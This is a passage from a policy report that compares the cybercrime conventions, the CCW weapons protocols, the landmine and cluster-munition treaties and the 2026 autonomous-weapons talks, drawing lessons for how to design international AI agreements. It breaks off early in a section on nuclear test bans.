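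Even that protocol lets states opt out in part. A state may decline to punish material that promotes discrimination without hatred or violence if it offers another remedy, such as a civil lawsuit. If its free-speech principles rule out that remedy too, it may reserve the right to do nothing about such material.

A second protocol, from 2022, gives investigators quicker access to electronic evidence, including directly from companies in other countries. The table takes the Convention on Cybercrime's status on 2 June 2026 from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), and a 4 December count for the later UN convention from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026).

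| Agreement | Opened for signature | Main subject | Parties | Signed but not ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | 2001 | Hacking, fraud, CSAM and copyright | 82 | 2 |
| First protocol | 2003 | Racist and xenophobic material | 38 | 9 |
| Second protocol | 2022 | Access to electronic evidence | 4 | 48 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | 2025 | Similar crimes, and evidence of any serious crime | 3 | 93 |

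The Budapest Convention's drafters put racist propaganda in a separate protocol, which kept the United States, the most important member, in the main treaty and still let 38 states go further. The United States could hardly have joined a treaty that included the offence, given its constitutional protection of speech. Without American membership, the convention would have been far less useful, because most of the data that foreign police want is in the United States. After 23 years, fewer than half of the convention's members have joined the protocol, and the United States, Britain and Japan have not even signed it.

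The two protocols also show how a criminal-law treaty tends to grow. One added crimes and the other added investigative powers. Neither limits what members' own intelligence services or armed forces may do to computers abroad.

### How the UN convention came about

Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but never signed it. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Alexander Seger, a former Council of Europe official, thinks Russian representatives misread one article as infringing their country's sovereignty. Russia then presented its own draft treaty in July 2016 at a forum held under the auspices of its security service, the FSB, and took another draft to the UN in October 2017.

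Western governments preferred to recruit more members for the Budapest Convention. But China and India had stayed out, and many developing countries saw it as a European project in which they had no say. In 2019 Russia and 17 co-sponsors persuaded the UN General Assembly to set up a negotiating committee, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The talks began in January 2022, and the Assembly adopted the resulting convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

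Russia wanted the UN cybercrime convention to cover extremism, trafficking in arms and drugs, and other offences committed with the help of computers. Other states wanted to keep to crimes such as hacking. They compromised with Article 4, which requires members to punish an act committed online if they have already agreed to punish it under another UN treaty. The negotiators took most of the core offences from the Budapest Convention. According to the CADE Project's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, the chair stressed that the aim was to prohibit acts by individuals, not to regulate the behaviour of states.

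### The disputed articles on abuse images

The article on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) was among the most contested in the final session, although no delegation defended the sexual abuse of children. Article 14 of the agreed text, given in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), requires members to outlaw producing, distributing, seeking out and possessing the material. Members may limit the offence to material that depicts an existing person, or to visual material. They may also exempt children who make images of themselves, and some private, consensual images of lawful conduct.

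Many governments thought these exceptions were too broad. Syria, speaking for a group of countries, asked to have them removed, and Saudi Arabia, Iran, Rwanda and Egypt feared that "without right" would create a loophole for abusers. Japan defended the phrase as balancing the fight against abuse with freedom of expression, and Switzerland argued that national authorities needed the exceptions to act against criminal material. Iran forced votes on deleting several paragraphs and lost. Nigeria dissociated itself from parts of Article 14 that it considered contrary to its laws and culture.

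Qatar, the first state to ratify the convention, went further. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that Qatar does not consider itself bound by Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover CSAM, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images. Qatar says they conflict with Islamic law, national legislation and its social values. It probably objects to the exceptions rather than the ban, since several governments with similar concerns had called for a stricter text. Either way, one of the convention's three parties has opted out of the rule that looked easiest to agree on.

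Article 16 is the first provision in a global treaty to make it a crime to share intimate images without consent. It covers a "visual recording" of an adult that was private at the time of recording. An AI-made fake does not record a private moment, so the article probably does not cover images from undressing tools, although the phrase "made by any means" could be read to include them.

The convention's rules on software also don't cover models trained to produce CSAM. Article 11 prohibits making, selling or possessing a program designed mainly for hacking, interception or sabotage, if the person intends it for one of those crimes. It exempts authorised security testing. But it applies only to the offences in Articles 7 to 10. Extending it to Article 14, which covers CSAM, would give national bans on such models an international basis. Members could still opt out of most of Article 11, as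 they can now.

### Evidence of any serious crime

The powers to collect and share evidence apply to many more crimes than the convention defines. Members can ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. The negotiators took this threshold from the UN's organised-crime treaty of 2000.

Each government sets its own maximum sentences, so each decides which of its crimes count as serious. Thailand, for example, has signed the convention and punishes insulting its king with up to 15 years in prison. A request for the private messages of a critic of the monarchy could therefore meet the threshold, even though no UN treaty makes such criticism a crime.

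To answer requests, members must have the legal powers to preserve and seize stored data, collect real-time records of who contacted whom, and intercept the content of messages. They do not have to store every citizen's communications, but rights groups told The Record (*US declines to join more than 70 countries*) that the convention would create a surveillance dragnet for crimes with no connection to technology. They expect authoritarian governments to use it against critics who have fled abroad. Technology companies worry, among other things, that prosecutors could treat legitimate security research as hacking.

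A government can refuse such a request on grounds that include harm to its sovereignty, security or other essential interests, and the treaty separately protects against discriminatory requests. Costa Rica, supported by France, Canada and the United States, wanted to list political offences as a further ground, but Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan objected and the final text leaves it out. These protections depend on the host government's willingness to refuse, so they do little for a dissident whose host government is on good terms with the government making the request.

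The Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of crimes unrelated to computers, without a four-year threshold. In *From Budapest to Hanoi*, Propp and Kennedy-Mayo (2025) find the two conventions similar in many respects and judge the UN treaty's safeguards stronger than those in the UN's earlier crime treaties. The Council of Europe called the new convention a narrow criminal justice treaty, largely consistent with its own.

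Much of the opposition is therefore to sharing powers with particular countries. Many members of the Budapest Convention are democracies, and they have had two decades to settle how to interpret it. The UN convention is open to every state, and its signatories include Russia, Iran and North Korea. A government may readily share a power with countries whose courts it trusts but refuse to share it with everyone. Advocates of a universal first agreement expect wide membership to make it easier, but that is less likely if the agreement also obliges members to hand over private data.

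Ian Tennant, who follows the talks for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, notes that the final treaty has a narrower list of crimes than the Russian drafts and adds general human rights safeguards. But governments that wanted its help with hacking, fraud and child abuse also had to accept its evidence powers. Many Western governments signed it, although CEPA reports that more than 40 governments, including the United States, had warned that states might abuse such a treaty to repress people at home and abroad.

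### Many signatures and few ratifications

At the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 states and organisations signed the treaty, including the EU, Britain, China and Russia. The United States sent its ambassador but did not sign, and the State Department said only that it "continues to review the treaty". Vietnam's was the only government represented by its head. Germany, Canada, Indonesia, India and Norway signed during 2026, which helped bring the total to 96 by 4 December, but the United States had still not signed.

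Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the convention, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. After the ceremony, Tennant predicted that reaching 40 "should not take long". Slow ratification does not mean the convention has failed, since the Budapest Convention needed only five ratifications and still took more than two and a half years to enter into force. But the terms on which the first three states joined are not encouraging. Qatar excluded three whole articles, and all three states rejected the clause that would let other members take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Russia also plans to attach reservations when it ratifies.

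The absence of the United States matters more than the number of ratifications. If it stays out, other members cannot use the convention to obtain the large amount of data stored there. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo quote an organisation working on transnational crime that put the treaty's practical value without American participation at "close to zero".

States have not agreed on how the convention's governing conference will work either. In January 2026 delegates met in Vienna to write the conference's rules of procedure, but could not agree on how much access to give outside observers, such as rights groups, companies and academics. The EU, Japan and Colombia were among those that wanted broad access. Russia and the African Group, represented by Egypt, wanted stricter vetting and no observers in the smaller working groups. Some delegations also wanted to stop observers from criticising particular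 governments. Tennant reports that on the last day the African Group rejected the final compromise proposed by the chair, Brazil's ambassador.

The dispute affects enforcement. Tennant's organisation blames a similar exclusion of outsiders for the failing review system of the UN's organised-crime treaty, under which nobody can properly monitor what members do. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that informal talks continued after January, but delegates had still not settled the rules by late November. The next formal session is in January 2027.

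### Pressure to add more crimes

When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it also told the committee to negotiate a protocol on additional crimes. Russia and its allies had promoted this idea before the main text was finished. *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, quotes a foreign ministry official who expects negotiations to begin in Vienna in January 2027. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* explains that the United States wants the committee to decide first whether a protocol is needed, since the convention is still untested.

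Russia has submitted a draft that covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder, statements about history and the criminal use of AI. Another clause would let states criminalize any other intentional unlawful act committed with a computer that causes substantial harm. Russia also proposes more electronic surveillance and undercover operations online.

China proposes to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Its proposal would also make companies liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services if they knew, or should have known, that customers were using those services for crime. This rule might cover some companies that host or sell access to AI models. Article 14 already applies to CSAM whatever tool an offender uses, so a protocol does not need to mention AI to cover CSAM made with it.

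The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand urge restraint in adding offences. Britain suggests asking of any new offence whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a real gap. Norway would exclude crimes that computers do not materially change. Brazil wants to address technology-facilitated violence against women and children but warns against including offences that lack international consensus.

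Even if negotiators agreed on a protocol, they could not adopt it soon, because the convention must have at least 60 parties before its conference can consider one. If the conference then fails to reach consensus, it can adopt the protocol by a two-thirds vote. For now, the campaign to add more crimes may make governments that fear the treaty's expansion less willing to ratify it.

### Talks on governments' own cyber operations

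Neither convention has led to binding limits on what governments do to one another's computers. The UN discusses that subject in a separate process, which began with a Russian resolution on information security in 1998, three years before the Budapest Convention. Crime negotiators are mostly justice officials who meet in Vienna, while the talks on state conduct take place in New York under the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. Success in one process therefore does little to change who negotiates in the other or what instructions they have from their governments.

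In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states, including one against damaging another state's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut the electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. The norms gave Ukraine no means of enforcement. American prosecutors later used criminal law to charge named Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but could not arrest them.

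The current forum, a permanent body called the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026. Delegates were still discussing how to carry out voluntary norms, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. They created two working groups, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping states build the capacity to protect it. Some governments have also objected to particular outside organisations taking part, much as they did in Vienna.

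Russia proposes a binding treaty on information security, arguing that international law has a gap in this area. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, describes the proposal as an attempt to build on the momentum of the cybercrime convention, and cites fears that a new treaty could weaken states' accountability and harm human rights. If the convention did encourage Russia's proposal, it also gave Western governments another reason to distrust that proposal.

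The UN convention might restrain states indirectly. Once a government had joined, sheltering ransomware gangs would break its duty to cooperate. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that other members could raise such failures at the conference that reviews implementation, even if they could not take the state to court. This would put some pressure on governments that tolerate criminals or use them as proxies. However, a government could avoid this pressure by assigning the work to its own officers, and the conference still has no rules of procedure.

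### Terrorism conventions followed the same pattern

The UN and its agencies have produced 19 treaties and protocols on specific terrorist acts since 1963. Separate agreements cover hijacking, hostage-taking, attacks on diplomats, bombings, the financing of terrorism and nuclear terrorism. Most oblige a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to prosecute or to extradite them.

India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, but the General Assembly has never adopted one. Delegations disagree about whether the definition of terrorism should cover people fighting foreign occupation or acts by a state's armed forces. The narrower treaties avoid both disputes by naming acts instead of defining terrorism. They also protect governments. The 1997 bombings convention excludes what armed forces do in their official duties if other international law governs it. The 2005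 nuclear terrorism convention leaves open whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons.

Each of these treaties may help bring offenders to trial, and the later ones were easier to write because the earlier ones supplied a model. But after six decades, governments have used that model mainly to reach more private offenders and have not used it to settle the dispute about their own forces.

### Starting an AI agreement with crimes

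An AI agreement that begins with crimes is likely to develop towards covering more offences and increasing police cooperation. That would help victims of abuse and fraud, but it would do little to prepare the United States and China to limit their own AI projects, because both could comply fully without disclosing anything about those projects.

Drafters who want a criminal-law treaty to lead to further AI agreements would have to add duties for companies, such as testing general image models before release. The cybercrime record suggests that governments will resist such duties. In 25 years of cybercrime treaties, they have been much more willing to expand police powers over companies' data than to agree on how companies should build their products.

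The phrase "without right" in an agreement on biological weapons would let governments exempt their own laboratories. Drafters could list the permitted purposes and also state that official authorisation is no defence for weapons work.

Evidence powers should extend only to the offences that the AI agreement lists. If they covered any crime that carries a long enough sentence under national law, they would bring disputed speech laws into a treaty about child abuse, and the United States might not join. Drafters can put contested offences, such as spreading false information with AI, in an optional protocol, as the Council of Europe did with racist propaganda. They should also settle the rules on observers before opening the treaty for signature, while governments that want the agreement still have a reason to compromise.

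Governments that want limits on state or frontier AI can negotiate them at the same time as a crime treaty, and should not wait for the treaty to produce them. Officials from defence ministries and AI regulators would handle the talks on limits. The crime talks could supply definitions and working contacts, but the cybercrime record gives no reason to expect those talks to bring concessions from a military or a national laboratory.

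## Choosing the members and the voting rule: landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

When Iran tried to delete paragraphs on abuse images from the UN cybercrime convention, the other delegations outvoted it. Governments negotiating limits on weapons can seldom outvote an objector, because the main military powers prefer forums with a *consensus rule*, under which any participating state can block a decision. The alternative is to begin with willing states, as Downs and his colleagues recommended, and hope that the others follow.

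The history of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) lets us compare the two approaches. Since 1980 governments have used the convention to ban weapons that few armies wanted. Twice, when its members could not agree on weapons that armies relied on, a group of states wrote a stricter treaty outside the CCW.

### A convention designed to grow

Almost all of the CCW's prohibitions are in separate protocols rather than in its main text. A state has to accept at least two of these protocols to join the convention, and conferences of the parties can add more protocols. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

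Protocol I, a single sentence from 1980, bans the use of any weapon whose primary effect is to injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Slivers of glass or plastic are examples, and a surgeon would struggle to find them. Hardly any army wanted such a weapon, because metal fragments do the same job. A mine with a plastic case remains lawful if the plastic is not the main cause of injury. Two other protocols from the same year restricted mines and incendiary weapons but banned neither outright.

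Protocol I was about as easy to reach as a first agreement can be, but there is little sign that it made later bans easier. The convention it belongs to contributed more, by giving governments a regular place to propose new rules.

### Why the ban on blinding lasers worked

Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject of laser weapons in the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought together doctors, lawyers and military specialists to study them. By 1995 the weapons were close to deployment. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes as well as optical sights, and a Chinese state company was advertising a portable laser for use against soldiers' eyesight. The United States had opposed a ban, but changed its policy that September. In October 1995 a CCW review conference in Vienna adopted Protocol IV, and the US Army cancelled its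 laser that month.

The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It leaves a good deal lawful:

- lasers that measure distance or guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind people by accident
- lasers aimed at optical equipment, such as the sights of a tank
- "dazzlers", which overwhelm a person's sight temporarily
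- developing, producing and keeping blinding lasers

States agreed to the ban largely because its wording was narrow. It did not cover the lasers that armies already depended on for aiming. No army had yet built its tactics around blinding people, so officers had no established weapon to defend. They also had reason to fear for their own troops, since a cheap, portable blinding weapon could easily spread to insurgents and criminals. The ICRC's doctors added that blindness disables a person more completely than most battlefield wounds and that medicine could do little to treat it.

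No army is known to have used lasers systematically to blind enemy soldiers since then. That is a good result, but it is unclear how much the ban contributed, because armies might have lost interest anyway. The cancelled American programme is the best evidence that the ban required a capable state to give something up, although the programme was small and the United States had already changed its policy.

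### Landmines and the move to Ottawa

The conference that banned blinding lasers could not agree on landmines, which armies had used for decades to protect borders and slow attackers. Delegates met again in Geneva and adopted an amended Protocol II in May 1996. It requires anti-personnel mines, the kind a person sets off, to contain enough metal for a detector to find. Mines laid outside marked and guarded areas must destroy or disable themselves after a set time. States could postpone some of these duties for up to nine years.

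About 40 governments already wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines, and Canada invited those that shared the goal to Ottawa in October 1996. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return and sign a treaty by December 1997. Austria supplied a draft. The final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority when consensus failed. The United States joined late and asked for changes, including an exception for the border between North and South Korea. The others refused, and the United States did not sign. Under the CCW's rules, the same objection would have stopped the treaty.

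In December 1997, 122 states signed the Ottawa Convention, which bans possessing or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten, with possible extensions, to clear mined land. The convention has no inspectorate. Members report on themselves, and campaigners publish an annual survey, the *Landmine Monitor*, which works much like the "fire alarm" systems in other treaties.

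Governments did the same with cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area and leave many unexploded. After a CCW conference in 2006 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate, Norway started separate talks, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. Article 21 lets members take part in military operations with states that still use the weapons, which made it easier for America's allies to join the convention.

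The breakaway made agreement inside the CCW harder. In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and India were prepared to accept a weaker protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States said this would cover about a third of its stockpile. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the 2008 treaty, rejected the draft because it would have given legal cover to newer models. They may have been right to protect the stricter standard, but the largest owners of cluster munitions ended up with no new limit.

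### What the breakaway treaties changed

| Agreement | How states agreed | Members | Major military powers outside | Declared stockpiles destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II on mines (1996) | Consensus | More than 100 | None of the largest | Not required |
| Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines (1997) | Two-thirds vote available | 161 after the withdrawals up to February 2026 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | More than 55 million mines |
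| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Two-thirds vote available | About 110 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | Nearly 1.5 million munitions, holding about 179 million bomblets |

Members gave up weapons, which makes both treaties deeper than anything the CCW has adopted. The treaties' effect on casualties is harder to measure. The *Landmine Monitor* recorded more than 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013, but more than 6,000 in 2024. Clearance and the end of several wars contributed to the fall. Fighting in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar, and homemade mines laid by armed groups, contributed to the later rise.

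The treaties also had some influence on states that stayed out. Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the United States has hardly used them since 1991. But Congress stopped American exports in 1992, five years before the mine treaty, so part of this restraint predates it. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and a political climate that made sales hard to approve. Several European investors had by then dropped makers of cluster munitions from their funds, so stigma may have influenced a company whose government had never signed the treaty banning them.

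The stigma did not stop states outside the treaties from using or supplying the weapons when they valued them enough. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022 and used cluster munitions from the first days of its invasion. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines in 2024.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The treaties also lost members because of Russia's conduct. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Convention that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the operation of the Ottawa Convention.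 The convention does not provide for suspension, and a withdrawal by a state at war cannot take effect until the war ends.

Only five of the 166 members left, and Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. But the five are among the members with the most reason to expect an attack. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when the danger seemed lower. A breakaway treaty seems to hold well among states that do not expect to need the weapon, but less well among those that face an armed state outside it.

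The amended Protocol II still binds the five states, and it also binds Russia and the United States. Diplomats who prefer consensus can fairly point out that this weaker rule covers both sides of the border.

### Autonomous weapons enter the same forum

CCW members held their first talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and handed the subject to a group of governmental experts in 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes such weapons as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The group soon agreed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. It has had much more difficulty agreeing on what, if anything, to prohibit.

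Support has grown for a *two-tier* approach, in which states would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war, and set limits and requirements for the rest. The prohibition might cover a swarm of drones sent into a city by operators who cannot predict what it will strike. A system that shoots down incoming missiles near a warship would remain lawful, with limits on where and how long it operates.

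The first tier covers weapons that cannot comply with the law, so by definition they have no legitimate use. Banning them sounds easy to accept but may add little, because using them is already illegal. How much the ban adds depends on whether states name particular types of weapon, and Bruun and colleagues report that states disagree about which types to name. The ICRC would ban autonomous systems designed to attack people, which would require military powers to give up weapons they may want.

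Two disputes about definitions were both about how many weapons the rules should cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states feared that it would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only systems that identify, select and engage a target. They warned that without "identify", the rules might extend to ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain thought that selecting a target already included identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the rules too far.

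States also disagreed about the human role. Most accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which the group's Dutch chair had proposed. Austria and Pakistan thought existing law implicitly required such control. The United States called it useful guidance for obeying the law. It has kept to that position in the talks, even though Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

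On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report by consensus. Its description of an autonomous weapon includes all three functions and refers to loss of life, so it follows the narrower position on both points. But it may be broader than governments intended in another respect. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted under that wording, because the battery can fire without it. The final text covers weapons and components "operating together", which could include a loose network of sensors and software whose roles change from one attack to the next. The chair said the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts this and expects such questions to return in any negotiation.

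Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complains that the report understates the group's progress, but considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### How many states wanted a treaty

By early September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They included 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. The organisation, which monitors governments' positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also counted 130 states that had at some point supported a binding instrument in general terms.

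Support was weaker among the states that participated most in the talks. Of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, 13 favoured a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position. A large majority in a UN vote may therefore include many governments that have few weapons at stake and took little part in the drafting.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to six, with seven abstentions, to call for the experts to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, voted against this one along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China abstained. In October 2026 an Assembly committee went further and called on the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States and Russia again voted against, and the count was 163 to five (Løvold, 2026,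 *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

### The review conference of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. In October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The deadline sought by the treaty's supporters had therefore slipped by a year before the conference opened on 16 November.

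Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the right of observers such as the European Union to speak. Russia then blocked the agenda on the first day. After that, the United States proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

Midway through the week, campaigners published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, more cautiously describes the same 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Some of them might have accepted a treaty but been unwilling to push for one.

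The main objections came from the United States, which preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, and Russia, which argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Russia also pointed to an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

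The text changed repeatedly as supporters tried to satisfy them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the stages below. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the outcome agrees with the news agencies' reports.

| When | What the conference had in front of it |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | A mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
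| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
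| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

States adopted the last version on 21 November. The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

"Elaborate" is a normal word in treaty mandates, although campaigners concentrated on the loss of "negotiate". The UN cybercrime committee had a mandate to "elaborate" a convention and rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and it produced a convention. The autonomous weapons mandate leaves the result open and requires consensus, so a state that opposes a binding protocol can take part for two years and then block it.

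### The case for consensus

A rule on weapons does little if it doesn't bind the armies that have them. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) lists Russia and the United States among the leading developers of AI weapons. A treaty without them would not cover many of the weapons it was written for. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is an extreme example. Although 122 states voted for it, no nuclear-armed state has joined, and no government has dismantled a warhead because of it.

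Consensus also keeps reluctant states in the talks. Russia and the United States accepted the laws-of-war principles that the experts adopted, but they might have ignored them if they had come from a meeting the two states did not attend. In 2025 most states still considered the CCW the best forum. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November result a "significant achievement". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward". Switzerland chaired the conference, so it had an interest in presenting the result as a success.

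States may also agree on more than the vote suggests. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build some autonomous weapons. Military powers had a similar fear about blinding lasers in 1995. The same fear about autonomous weapons could lead them to accept a ban on transfers to armed groups well before they accept limits on their own forces.

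### The case against it

Under a consensus rule, a state that intends to refuse loses nothing by waiting, while states that want an agreement keep making concessions. In November the supporters gave up the protocol, the prohibitions and the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia accepted no new obligation in return. The CCW last adopted a new protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left after a war.

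Delay also helps the states that refuse. Governments banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them. Activists told ABC News that drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, although armies have not yet deployed them widely. If they do by 2028, officers will have tactics and budgets to defend, as they did with landmines in 1996.

The CCW's record suggests that consensus works when the states able to block a rule have little to lose from it. When those states value a weapon, consensus has produced modest restrictions or nothing. Trying the CCW first was still useful in the 1990s, because the talks on mines showed which governments wanted a ban. When the talks failed, Canada had a reason to invite those governments to negotiate one elsewhere.

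A middle course is to negotiate with the military powers but put the text to a vote if consensus fails. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three. Russia and China abstained, but they had helped shape the text, and China joined in 2020. The United States voted for it and signed but never ratified it. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could take the same approach over the next two years, and decide now that they will hold a vote if any state blocks consensus.

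### When a breakaway AI treaty would still matter

An AI treaty without the United States or China would start at a disadvantage that the landmine treaty did not have. Dozens of the states that signed in Ottawa had mines to destroy, whereas most frontier models come from those two countries.

The treaty's members would need control over something that states outside it want. They could control access to their own markets, as the European Union does when it bans tools for producing abuse images even if the provider is foreign. They could also control supplies of chipmaking machines and memory. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make much of the memory those chips need. Without such leverage, the treaty would resemble the nuclear ban, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

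Members would also need to benefit even if nobody else joined, which was Downs's condition for starting small. Clearing a minefield protects the farmers who live beside it whatever Russia does. Removing tools for producing abuse images from members' markets and prosecuting the sellers would also protect some children immediately. A promise not to build dangerously capable models protects members much less if American and Chinese companies keep building them.

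The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention suggest that members must also be able to keep the rule safely while outsiders break it. Costa Rica could renounce autonomous weapons with almost no loss of security, but Estonia could not. A treaty that restricted only systems designed to attack people, and left defences against missiles and drones lawful, would be more likely to keep members that feel threatened. America's allies would probably also need a provision like Article 21, since they could not otherwise fight alongside American forces.

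Finally, stigma can influence outsiders only if people can see what they do. A mine leaves a casualty and fragments that investigators can identify. After a drone strike, often only the operator knows whether a person or a program chose the target, and a software update can change which of them does so overnight. Members could require their own forces and weapons suppliers to keep records of who approved each attack. If enough customers demanded such records, exporters outside the treaty might build record-keeping into all their systems.

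A treaty on abuse images, or on safety testing for models sold in members' markets, could meet most of these conditions, and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people could meet some. A cap on frontier training would meet almost none unless members were willing to withhold chips, or the machines that make them, from countries that refused to join, and to endure the retaliation that would follow.

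## Writing the next step into the first agreement: nuclear testing and the ozone layer

States that join a first agreement can use its text to commit themselves to a later step. Governments did this in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and in the ozone treaties of the 1980s. In the first, the nuclear powers promised to keep negotiating towards a complete ban on tests. The UN adopted one 33 years later, but it is still not in force. The ozone treaties' members set dates, appointed scientific panels and let themselves tighten limits by vote. In 1985 they required no cuts, but by 1990 they had agreed to stop producing the main ozone-damaging gases.

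### Why underground tests stayed legal

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a nuclear test ban in 1958, when fallout from atmospheric tests was alarming people around the world. In April 1959, Britain and the United States proposed a partial ban as a first step, according to Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty*, an essay the IAEA published for the treaty's tenth anniversary. The Soviet Union rejected partial bans three times before accepting one.

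The three governments could not agree on how to check for underground tests. A small underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. According to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the United States eventually said it would accept as few as seven, but the Soviet Union refused. The two sides also disagreed about whether a government could veto an inspection and where to put permanent monitoring posts.

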